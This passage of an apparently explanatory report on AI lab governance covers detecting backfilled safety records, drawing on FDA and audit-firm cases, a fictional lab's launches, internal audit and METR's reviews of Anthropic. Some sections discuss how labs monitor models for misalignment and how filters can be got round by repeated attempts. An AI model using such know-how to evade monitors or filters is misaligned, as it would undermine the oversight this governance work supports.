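| Nightly hash with an outside custodian | A mismatch doesn't show what changed | Thousands of automatic entries, or records too sensitive to share |
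| Nightly hash and a release gate | Takes engineering work and covers only connected systems | Frequent releases of models that could cause severe harm |

None of these methods needs a blockchain, the kind of shared public ledger that cryptocurrencies use. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which proposes a log of public contributions to AI governance, likewise concludes that an organisation can keep a signed log itself and lodge evidence with an outside party from time to time.

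Copies work less well for test results and deployment settings, which may change hundreds of times a day and could reveal dangerous capabilities. A frontier lab would do best to use full copies for decision and exemption records and a nightly hash for everything else. If the custodian also receives the deployment list, it can tell the board about any launch without a record, such as C.

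## Finding missing and backfilled records

Hashes held by an outsider let a checker detect changes to records already in a lab's log. They are less useful when a record arrives late or the lab never set up such a log, so the checker also needs ordinary evidence such as emails, access logs and people's recollections. A checker can see a gap in a review file, but a backfilled record, written afterwards and presented as if it dated from the time, can hide the fact that nobody did the work.

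Regulators have caught many drug makers and audit firms with missing or backfilled records, often by comparing the suspect record with another that nobody had thought to alter.

### Signatures from people who were not there

In March 2008, the FDA inspected generic drug maker Ranbaxy's factory in Batamandi, India. The factory's records contained the initials of supervisors who had supposedly checked that staff cleaned the equipment and followed each manufacturing step. The inspectors compared these initials with the log security guards kept at the gate.

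The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) lists 14 cases in which people signed cleaning records but did not appear in the gate log for that day. Four batch records had the same fault. In three more cases, the employees had left work before they supposedly carried out the step.

Ranbaxy replied that the gate log was never meant to be accurate, but in the same paragraph used it to show that one employee had been present on every other day he signed. It also said that another supervisor thought he could check a step without being there, and had asked a colleague to bring the paperwork to him at a different site. He may have believed this, but the FDA answered that a second signature exists to catch human error, and nobody can do that by reading a cleaning log afterwards. For the employees who had left early, Ranbaxy relied on interviews but sent the FDA no record of those interviews.

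A lab can run the same check with leave calendars and login records. If a reviewer signed B's test report while on holiday and never opened the file, the signature shows at most that the reviewer trusted the report's author. Door logs are weaker evidence at a company where people often work from home.

### Test dates that fitted the schedule too well

Drug makers test stored samples at fixed intervals, such as three, six and nine months, to find out how long a drug keeps its strength. In February 2006, FDA inspectors at Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant found hundreds of these samples in refrigerators, although many were meant to be stored at room temperature or in harsher conditions. The logbooks did not record which samples were in the refrigerators, how long they had been there or why.

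Ranbaxy then audited its own data. A letter from the FDA (2009) describes the results. Tests that Ranbaxy had reported at three, six and nine months had often taken place on the same day or within a few days of each other. All 171 test reports on refrigerated samples had wrong dates. An audit of Ranbaxy's pending drug applications found another 2,257 errors in test dates.

The original dates had matched the required schedule, so a reader who checked only whether each test was on time would have found nothing wrong. Real schedules slip when a machine breaks or someone is ill, so a review file deserves a closer look if every record is exactly on time, in the same format and without a correction. An automated system can also produce this pattern without any backfilling. Writing style is a poor way to spot backfilled records now that a language model can draft six in a minute and make each sound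 different.

Corrections need to be checked against the raw data because they can conflict, as Ranbaxy's did. In 2007 it sent the FDA two sets of corrected reports for the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Only one set noted that samples had spent up to 116 days in a refrigerator, and some test dates and results also differed. Three employees had prepared, checked and approved each set.

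In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports from the plants concerned, and in 2009 it largely stopped reviewing applications that relied on Paonta Sahib's data until it had assessed whether the data were valid. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* announced a court-enforced agreement in January 2012 that required Ranbaxy to hire outside experts to audit its applications and to set up a separate office of data reliability. The government had found backdated tests and results for samples that did not exist.

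*Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013) reports that Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013 as part of a $500 million settlement. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, the false test dates the subsidiary admitted concerned antibiotics from another plant, in Dewas. The signatures at Batamandi were a separate matter. Dinesh Thakur, the former Ranbaxy executive who brought the whistleblower lawsuit, received about $48.6 million.

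### Data deleted two days after the inspectors called

Backfilling is much harder to find when the audit trail is gone. The US company Applied Therapeutics tested the drug govorestat on 47 children with galactosemia, a rare inherited disease. On 25 March 2024, the FDA gave notice that it would inspect one of the trial sites. Two days later, a vendor working for the company deleted electronic test data for all 47 patients, along with the audit trails.

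According to the FDA's warning letter *Applied Therapeutics, Inc. MARCS-CMS 696833* (2024), the company said that the vendor had acted without consulting it, that everything except 11 tests had been recovered from a backup, and that it still had PDF and paper copies of the scores. The FDA was not satisfied, because without the original data and audit trails it could not verify the scores or judge the effect of any errors. The timing looks bad, but the letter makes no finding about the vendor's motive.

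At a trial site, the inspectors also found a dosing mistake that Applied Therapeutics had known about and left out of its application. Because of a mislabelled product, patients received only 80% of the planned dose between March and June 2021. The company told the trial sites in June 2021, but the report it sent the FDA in December 2023 gave the planned doses. A checker at a lab could likewise compare the settings in B's test plan with those the test system logged.

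The FDA rejected govorestat in November 2024. Fierce Biotech's *Applied Therapeutics CEO steps down in wake of FDA rejection* reports that by late December the company's share price had fallen about 90% and its chief executive had left. Cooley's *Beware of BIMO* (2025) notes that the dosing error was not on the list of problems inspectors gave the company at the end of their visit. A company that fixes only the problems on the first list may therefore miss a more serious one.

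A lab should suspend deletion in every system that holds review records, including its vendors' systems, before it tells anyone that a check is coming.

### Second logbooks, rubbish bags and machine data

In recent cases, inspectors have found missing records by looking beyond the official file. *FDA warns firm in India for falsified logbooks* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes an inspection of Dabur India, which makes over-the-counter medicines. The company took several days to produce a logbook of equipment use, and the one it provided looked "newly created". The original, which turned up in the document room, listed several products for the US market that were missing from the new version.

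The FDA put Dabur's products on import alert, which lets officials hold them at the border. According to GMP Insiders' *FDA Warning Letter Analysis*, the agency also asked for a qualified outsider to interview current and former employees, and for the company to say whether those responsible could still influence its data. Former employees are useful witnesses because they no longer depend on the company for a salary, although some may hold a grudge.

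*FDA Warning Letter*, an account of the FDA's letter of 3 March 2026, describes an Indian testing laboratory where an investigator found two rubbish bags of torn-up test records. The official records of one study contained only handwritten values. The account also mentions pre-signed and backdated data. The equivalents of the torn-up records at an AI lab are deleted test runs, private notebooks and abandoned chat channels.

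*Fake Data, Failed Tests, and More* (The FDA Group, 2025) reports that three managers at Tyche, an Indian maker of drug ingredients, helped create a backdated calculation sheet to show to FDA investigators. Operators also admitted inventing temperatures for a drying oven that had been switched off. The batch from that oven later failed a test for leftover solvents, so the invented temperatures had hidden a real fault.

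Machine data can expose this kind of fabrication. Citeline's *Human-Machine Interface Ratted On Apollo Workers Who Fibbed Batch Data* describes another drug company where data from the production equipment contradicted what workers had written. If an evaluation report claims that a lab ran 200 hacking tasks on 26 February, the computing cluster should have a record of a job of about the right length on that date.

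### Computer clocks at Deloitte Canada

Financial auditors sign each working paper to show who did or reviewed the work and when. Until November 2016, the software at Deloitte's Canadian firm let auditors choose the date. An update then made the software take the date from the user's computer, so some auditors set their computer clocks back. The *Settlement Agreement* between the firm and CPA Ontario, the province's professional body for accountants, records 930 backdated sign-offs in at least 39 audits. More than half were made after Deloitte had issued its report on the client's accounts.

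Staff at Deloitte's national office had foreseen this. They considered telling auditors not to change their clocks, but feared that a warning would spread the idea. They also believed the firm could neither prevent nor detect the practice. After an audit partner raised the alarm in February 2018, the firm found a way to lock the clocks by early March. Two other partners had learned of the practice a year earlier and objected to it within their own teams, but had not told the firm's leaders.

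A quality check had prompted much of the backdating. CPAB's *Order* (2021), from Canada's audit regulator, explains that teams ran a program to find missing or out-of-order sign-offs, then asked colleagues, including partners, to add the missing ones with earlier dates. *FDA Warning Letter for inadequate Batch Record Review* describes a cruder version at a Chinese drug ingredient maker, where quality staff left sticky notes telling operators to fill in missing data. A lab's index of 20 expected records could also prompt staff to backfill. If the safety office demands six missing documents the night before a board meeting, staff will probably supply all six, even if they have to write them that night.

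Deloitte had trouble finding out how far the backdating had spread. Its computer event logs went back at most six months, so investigators found most cases by reading about 83,000 emails. They also held about 100 interviews. They could easily have missed any backdating that nobody had mentioned in writing. The event logs were also ambiguous, since an auditor could work for hours with the clock set correctly and turn it back for a minute to sign.

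The auditors said they had wanted to record when they actually did the work. Deloitte accepted this and concluded that they had "tried to do the right thing but in the wrong way". But CPA Ontario's investigators found that many of the dates the auditors chose did not match when they had finished the work. Some auditors also admitted that they had wanted to avoid the inconvenience of adding a note to explain the delay. Deloitte maintained that its audits were sound and found no reason to withdraw any report. That may be right, but its reviewers had not rated the importance of 731 of the 930 sign-offs.

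The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), fined Deloitte Canada $350,000 in September 2021. Going Concern's *Deloitte Canada Fined $350,000 By the PCAOB For Fudging Audit Workpapers* quotes the PCAOB's order, which covers at least six company audits and two quarterly reviews under US rules. Deloitte neither admitted nor denied the PCAOB's findings, but it admitted to CPA Ontario that it had breached professional rules, and paid a C$900,000 fine and C$695,000 in costs.

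The regulators credited Deloitte for reporting itself. Hay & Watson, a smaller audit firm, lost its registration after giving PCAOB inspectors backdated papers without telling them about the backdating, according to Compliance Week's *Hay & Watson loses PCAOB registration over altered audit docs*.

Adjustable clocks are still a problem. In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Fareva Amboise, a French drug manufacturer whose employees could change system dates without restriction, according to *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion*. A lab should lock its clocks and keep its event logs for as long as it keeps the review file.

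### Closing the file on a fixed date

The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the US standard on audit documentation, makes late changes easier to see by setting a deadline for closing the file. Auditors must finish their work and their reviews before they release the report. They then have 14 days to assemble the final file. After that they cannot delete anything, and every addition must show the date, the preparer's name and the reason.

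Auditors used to have 45 days to assemble their final documentation. The PCAOB (2024) shortened the limit, partly to leave less time for improper alterations (CPA Practice Advisor, *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*). The regulator also enforces the deadline when nobody has falsified anything. For example, it sanctioned Goldman & Company for assembling a file too late (Accounting Today, *PCAOB sanctions three firms*).

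Version 4.1 of our fictional lab's model launched on 16 March. If the lab had the 14 days that auditors get to close a file, the file would close on 30 March, a week after the board relied on it. Launch day is a better closing date because all 20 records are due by then. The lab would still add incident reports and later reviews to the file, marked with the date they were added.

Under AS 1215, an auditor who later finds that the file does not show whether someone did the work must use "persuasive other evidence" to prove that it was done. A spoken explanation can clarify written evidence but is not enough alone. Likewise, if B's monitoring plan is missing and the safety lead remembers writing it, a lab should look for a draft, an email or an alert set up under the plan.

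### Honest late entries and notes to file

A late entry is a record made after the event and openly marked as such, with its true date and a reason. Canadian auditors already have a simple rule for this. If they cannot sign on the day they finish the work, they sign with the actual date and add a note of when they finished. For B's minutes, a late entry might begin:

"The secretary wrote these minutes of the 9 March panel meeting on 22 March, from the attached handwritten notes. They are late because the secretary was on sick leave."

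A reader can see that the minutes were written 13 days after the meeting and can compare them with the notes. If the secretary had put only "9 March" at the top, the same text could mislead a director about how fresh the secretary's memory was. Even if the text of a backfilled record is true, the record is a problem because it gives the reader a false reason to trust it.

Some of Deloitte's auditors backdated because the honest method was more trouble, so a lab should make the honest method easier. It could use these rules:

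1. Anyone responsible for a record can add it late, and the system supplies the date of entry.
2. The author gives the date of the event, the reason for the delay, and the source, such as notes, messages or memory.
3. The earlier state of the file stays visible, including the gap.
4. The lab does not discipline people for lateness that they report themselves. It does discipline anyone who gives a false date or asks a colleague to give one.
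5. A late entry can document an earlier approval but cannot create one. If nobody approved B before launch, a later signature counts only from the day of signing.

This leniency covers only the paperwork, so a manager who knowingly launched B without its filter would still have to answer for that. Some staff might exploit it by filing everything late. The timeliness score limits this because late entries still count as late, and a team with many of them should have to explain why.

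Proven falsification needs a stricter response. When the FDA finds fraudulent data in a drug application, it ordinarily intends to refuse or withdraw approval, even if the company offers to amend the application with better data. The company has to file a new application that identifies the false parts, and its chief executive or another responsible official must certify that the new application is true. A lab that finds a falsified test result behind an approval should rerun the test, make the decision again, and keep the false result in the file, labeled as false.

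Clinical trial staff often explain a gap with a "note to file", a short signed memo that accompanies or replaces the missing record. Inspectors tend to distrust these memos because staff usually write them long afterwards and have an interest in making the gap look harmless. A note such as "The minutes were not filed because of an oversight, with no effect on safety" gives a reader nothing to check. Many similar notes also suggest that staff keep explaining the same fault without fixing it.

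A useful note about a missing record says that the record does not exist and attaches any other evidence of what happened. For example: "Nobody took minutes on 9 March. Two members' own notes from that day are attached, and both mention the condition about the filter. From 1 April the panel will not start a meeting without a secretary." A director can compare the two members' notes and, in May, check whether every meeting since 1 April had a secretary.

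### Checks a lab can run

The regulators' methods work on a lab's records with small changes. Each can also turn up a mismatch that has an innocent cause.

| Check | Example at the lab | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the stated date with the metadata | A plan dated 13 March has a creation time of 22 March | Someone copied or converted an older file |
| Check where the signer was | The signer was on leave and never logged in | They signed on paper and a colleague scanned it |
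| Look for gaps in numbering | The file holds test runs 41, 42 and 45 | Runs 43 and 44 crashed, and their logs are elsewhere |
| Look for implausible uniformity | Ten reviewers gave identical reasons | They all used a suggested wording |
| Match two independent records | A report claims a test that the cluster never ran | The team used another cluster |
| Ask the named signer | The signer does not recognise the document | They have forgotten a routine signature |

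Two records are independent only if different people or systems made them. If the product manager wrote both the test summary and the slide based on it, their agreement adds very little evidence that either is accurate.

The interviewer should ask the signer an open question, such as "When did you write this, and what did you write it from?" It is best to save copies of the files and logs first and then interview people separately, so that nobody can adjust the evidence to fit the answers. The interviewer should also make a dated record of each interview.

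### Six records in 40 minutes

On the evening of 22 March, feature B's review file had 14 of its 20 records. By the next morning, the day of the board meeting, it had all 20, but none of the six new records was labeled as a late entry.

| Record | Date on the document | Created in the file on 22 March |
|---|---|---|
| Note that no outside tester took part | 23 February | 21:14 |
| Minutes of the panel meeting | 9 March | 21:19 |
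| Reviewers' questions and answers | 10 March | 21:26 |
| Monitoring plan | 13 March | 21:37 |
| Proof that the filter was on for every account | 15 March | 21:45 |
| Check of live settings | 16 March | 21:54 |

The dates on the documents span three weeks, and the creation times span 40 minutes. This looks like backfilling, but the creation times prove only when the documents reached the review file. A checker has to rule out several other explanations:

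- **An automatic transfer from another system.** The old system should still have the originals and their history. A transfer usually takes seconds, so gaps of five to 11 minutes make this unlikely.
- **A batch of filing.** Someone may have spent the evening searching an inbox for documents that already existed. Identical attachments on earlier emails would confirm this.
- **A change of format.** Saving a document as a PDF can give it a new creation time, but the source document should have an older editing history.
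- **A date that refers to the event.** If the form has only one date field, the secretary may have entered the date of the meeting in good faith.
- **A wrong clock.** A time zone error could account for some hours but not for three weeks. The server's own log would show a larger fault.
- **An honest late entry without its label.** The author may not have known the rule, so the checker should find out whether anyone had explained it.

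Suppose the checker works through the six records and finds the following:

| Record | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tester note | The evaluation lead wrote it on 22 March; purchasing records confirm that the lab hired no tester | True, but backfilled |
| Minutes | The secretary had emailed an identical file to the panel on 10 March | Made on time, filed late |
| Questions and answers | The text matches chat messages from 9 and 10 March | Made on time, filed late |
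| Monitoring plan | No earlier draft exists; the safety lead says the product manager asked for a date before launch | Backfilled, and no plan existed at launch |
| Proof of the filter | The deployment log shows that the filter was off for business accounts on 15 March | Backfilled and false |
| Check of live settings | The named security engineer did not write it, and the log contradicts it | Backfilled and false, with a false signature |

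Two of the six records are merely late. Treating all six as fraud would be unfair to the secretary and would discourage other staff from filling gaps. The evaluation lead broke a rule but recorded a true fact, and can replace the note with an entry labelled as late. The two false records are far more serious, and the checker still has to find out who wrote them, because the person named on a document may not have written it.

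The interviews may take days, but the lab could compare the filter report with the deployment log in a few minutes, before the board meets. Management can then tell the directors that six records arrived overnight, that an inquiry has begun, and that business customers have been using B without its filter for a week. The lab can turn on the filter or shut off B that morning, before it knows who backdated the report.

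## Choosing who checks and what they may see

The board has to decide who will investigate feature B's backfilled records. The product manager may have written some of them, and the executives who told the board that B had passed have an interest in the answer. The board can ask one of its own directors, employ staff, use internal audit, hire an outside reviewer or leave the matter to a regulator.

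### Five possible checkers

| Checker | Independence | Skill | Speed | Cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director or board committee | High, unless the director is also an executive | Often limited on technical points | Hours for one record | Low | Broad legal right to company records |
| Board staff | High if the board hires, pays and can dismiss them | Good in a few fields | Days | A few salaries | Whatever the board arranges |
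| Internal audit | Moderate: reports to the board but works alongside the people it checks | Strong on controls, weaker on AI | Days to weeks | A permanent team | Meant to be unrestricted |
| Hired outside reviewer | Depends on who chooses, pays and can end the contract | Can be the best on model risks | Weeks to months | High, including employees' time | Whatever the contract allows |
| Regulator's auditor | Highest | Varies | Months, with long gaps between visits | Mostly employees' time | Legal powers, within limits |

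A director is the quickest checker for a narrow question, such as whether anyone signed a decision on C. But directors have other jobs, and few could tell a demanding set of hacking tasks from an easy one.

Two or three people who work only for the board could do much more. Most of the work of checking B's six records is comparing dates, logs and messages, which an engineer and a former auditor could do in a few days. The board would have to arrange read-only accounts for them, because the legal right to inspect records belongs to the directors.

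The lab can neither choose nor dismiss a regulator's auditor, which is a great advantage when the board itself is under suspicion. But such an auditor is little help when directors need an answer within a week, and even the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could come long after a launch.

### What internal audit can do

Most large companies already have an internal audit unit for this kind of work. Jonas Schuett (2024) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that such a unit could find weak risk management practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

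Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide its possible work into three levels. Each level matches one of the problems with version 4.1:

| Level | What auditors examine | Problem in version 4.1 | Cost | How fast findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and whether tests and filters work | Whether B's 23% score is right | High | Fast |
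| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | B's filter was off for business accounts | Medium | At a medium pace |
| Governance | Release gates, escalation and overrides | C never went to the reviewers | Low | Slowly |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. They suggest that a lab could start cheaply, because auditors with ordinary training could find the faults with B's filter and with C. Only checking the test score requires AI specialists, who are scarce. Gomez and colleagues still consider model audits the most direct way to learn about dangerous capabilities, so a lab must eventually include them.

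A lab can staff the unit itself, outsource it, or employ a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues find the mixed arrangement most promising. The executive can see the most sensitive material, while the specialists see only what they need.

Deciding when to audit is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover three or more launches at once. Auditors could instead test the release gate every quarter and look at individual launches when something seems wrong.

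Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. Capture is the most serious danger for a board that doubts its chief executive. The board's committee should therefore appoint the audit chief, set their pay and meet them without executives in the room. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatory companies to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them decide who does the checking.

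### Small and large outside reviews

An outside review can be almost a formality or a serious investigation. Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a compliance review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Published policies and organisation charts | Also internal reports, system documents and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice, monitoring systems and code |
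| Disclosure | The fact that a review took place | Overall result to the public, summary to key stakeholders | Summary to the public, details to key stakeholders |
| Effect on releases | None | Some wait until the lab complies in a few key areas | Some wait until the lab complies in key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the lab chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would be nearly useless to the board of our fictional lab, because the reviewer would read the safety framework, find a safety panel on the organisation chart, and never learn that C existed. Under the middle version, the reviewer might learn about C if somebody mentioned it in an interview. The comprehensive version gives the reviewer the best chance of finding a launch without a decision, because it includes access to the systems that show what is live.

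The larger reviews also take more of managers' and lawyers' time, and some of the cost is the same for companies of any size. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, so a review may improve record-keeping before the reviewer arrives. They also warn that a mistaken review can create a false sense of security. A board that is told an outside firm reviewed the company should ask which version of the review the firm did.

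### How a perfect file can support a poor decision

A compliance review does not establish whether the framework was any good. Suppose the lab's framework requires B's system to refuse at least 90% of test requests for help with a cyberattack. With the filter on, the system refused 57 of 60, or 95%. The reviewers were independent, the chair signed on time, and all 20 records are in the file, so a compliance reviewer would correctly pass the safety review.

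An adequacy reviewer would ask what happens when somebody keeps trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 14 succeeds is:

**1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%**

Real attempts are not independent, so a skilled attacker who learns from each refusal might need far fewer. The 90% limit may therefore be much too low for a filter that has to stop determined people, unless the lab also detects and bans them. The complete file does not make the decision a good one, but it makes this error easy to find because it contains both the limit and the test results.

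A lab can also reach a sound conclusion on poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model, or a weaker one, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

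METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, had appeared since the model's release. A board should likewise ask its checker both whether the conclusion is right and whether the file supports it. If the conclusion is right but the file doesn't support it, the lab was right by luck and may be wrong about the next release.

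### What an auditor takes on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's own claims.

| Level | What the auditor still takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company supplies; the findings are mainly about one system | The best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
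| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more private information and examines the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced labs |
| AAL-3 | Less again, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Very little: the auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, an auditor might receive a folder with the decisions on A and B, confirm both signatures, and have to trust that the folder was complete. At AAL-2, the auditor would probably ask for the deployment log and find C. An auditor at either level could not reliably catch a lab that had also falsified the log.

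Several of the people behind the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if labs adopted it. They admit that nobody can yet provide the higher levels of assurance, which a suspicious board would most want, and this makes the proposal more credible. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the facts they rest on change.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

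METR has examined Anthropic's claims with two very different kinds of access. For the earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report. They described their review, published on 20 October, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. METR made small changes to wording and method after hearing from the company.

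The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anthropic's public report has a long appendix on how the company monitors models that its own staff use. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that the company had removed from the public version, and these led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful outsider who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. Directors who receive a shortened report run the same risk, so they should ask what was cut and whether it would change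 the conclusion.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. It had only the company's account, not the logs, so it could not compare the two, however expert its reviewers were.

The later arrangement gave METR much more access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

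The team used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models for free.

The team could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public report described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate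 was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence was withheld, but they have to trust that METR interpreted it well.

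Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. Cotra also thinks that labs' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, and that evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence. That criticism is fair for broad claims about risk, but it applies less to a claim that reviewers approved feature B on 9 March, which a checker can settle with a few records.

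Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but a bank cannot remove its examiners.

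METR's published criticism of Anthropic is good evidence that the evaluators were not simply doing the company a favour, but it cannot show what a less friendly evaluator would have found. The practical answer for a board is to use METR or a similar group for its expertise and have someone with no ties to the lab check the basic records.

### Who should choose and pay the checker

The best experimental evidence on this question comes from audits of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported high emissions could lose a client.

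In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They assigned 233 at random to a new system, which made four changes:

- Chance decided which auditor each plant got.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
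- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

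Because the researchers made the changes together, nobody can tell from the main comparison how much of the effect came from the payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors to choose from, while few groups can assess a frontier model. An engineer can put a second probe in a chimney, but nobody can measure a model's true risk that way. So the lesson applies best to questions with a definite answer, such as whether B's filter was on, and less well to whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

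A lab's board could still copy most of the design. A board committee, not the chief executive, would pick the reviewer and agree a fixed fee before the work began. Management could not end the contract early, and a second reviewer would repeat some of the checks. Once there were enough reviewers, several labs could pay into a common pool that assigned them by lottery. Brundage and colleagues want similar protections, including standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor and waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms.

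METR's refusal of payment removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator that relies on a company for access may still hesitate to offend it. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### Secret and hazardous material

Labs have good reasons to limit what checkers see. A file on B might contain working attack methods, ways around the filter, customer data and details useful to a rival. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure covers third parties in general, so it is weak evidence of how often reviewers are to blame.

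Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

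Most questions about whether a review took place need very little dangerous material. The lab could divide the records for version 4.1 into four tiers:

| Tier | Material | Who sees it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision and exemption records, deployment list, proof of conditions | All directors and checkers | Board papers |
| 2 | Test reports, minutes, messages, filter settings | Board staff, internal audit, outside reviewer | Read-only account that logs each file they open |
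| 3 | The 200 hacking tasks, transcripts, known ways around the filter | Two or three named experts | Reading room at the lab |
| 4 | Model weights | Nobody outside the lab | Lab staff run a test that the checker has chosen, while the checker watches |

Tier 1 records are enough to discover that C has no decision, and tier 2 records are enough to discover that B's filter was off. If management refuses to show a director the tier 1 records on security grounds, the director should be suspicious.

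In a reading room, the expert works on the lab's computer, leaves phones outside and has any notes checked before taking them away. This protects the material but lets the lab see what interests the expert. To prevent this, someone from the board's staff could check the notes instead of the product team. Gomez and colleagues list further options, including expiring access and limits on how much a person can open at a time. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. The expert would then have to trust the summary, so it would be better to let one cleared person compare it with the original.

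Anthropic decides which of METR's findings fall into a protected category. This is understandable in a first arrangement, but it lets the party with the most to hide settle disputes over redactions. A lab could refer those disputes to the board's committee instead. The directors should receive the full report whatever the public sees, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. If the lab removes anything, the published version should disclose the removal and state whether the conclusion depends on the removed material, which is the rule METR obtained.

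### Lawyers and written dissent

A lab's lawyers may object that a record is privileged. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications it had with its lawyers to get legal advice. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege covers the communication and not the underlying facts. A memo asking a lawyer whether the lab is liable for B's missing filter may be privileged, but the fact that the filter was off is not. Emailing the deployment log to a lawyer does not make the log privileged either.

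The lawyers have a stronger point about outside reviewers, because a lab that shows one a privileged memo may lose the right to withhold that memo from an opponent in court. The simplest solution is to keep legal advice in a separate folder and list only its date, author and subject in the review file. Exemptions that depend on a lawyer's opinion are harder to handle, as the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo showed. The lab could name its senior lawyer in the framework as one of the people who must approve exemptions. The lawyer's signature would then record a business decision, which is much less likely to be privileged.

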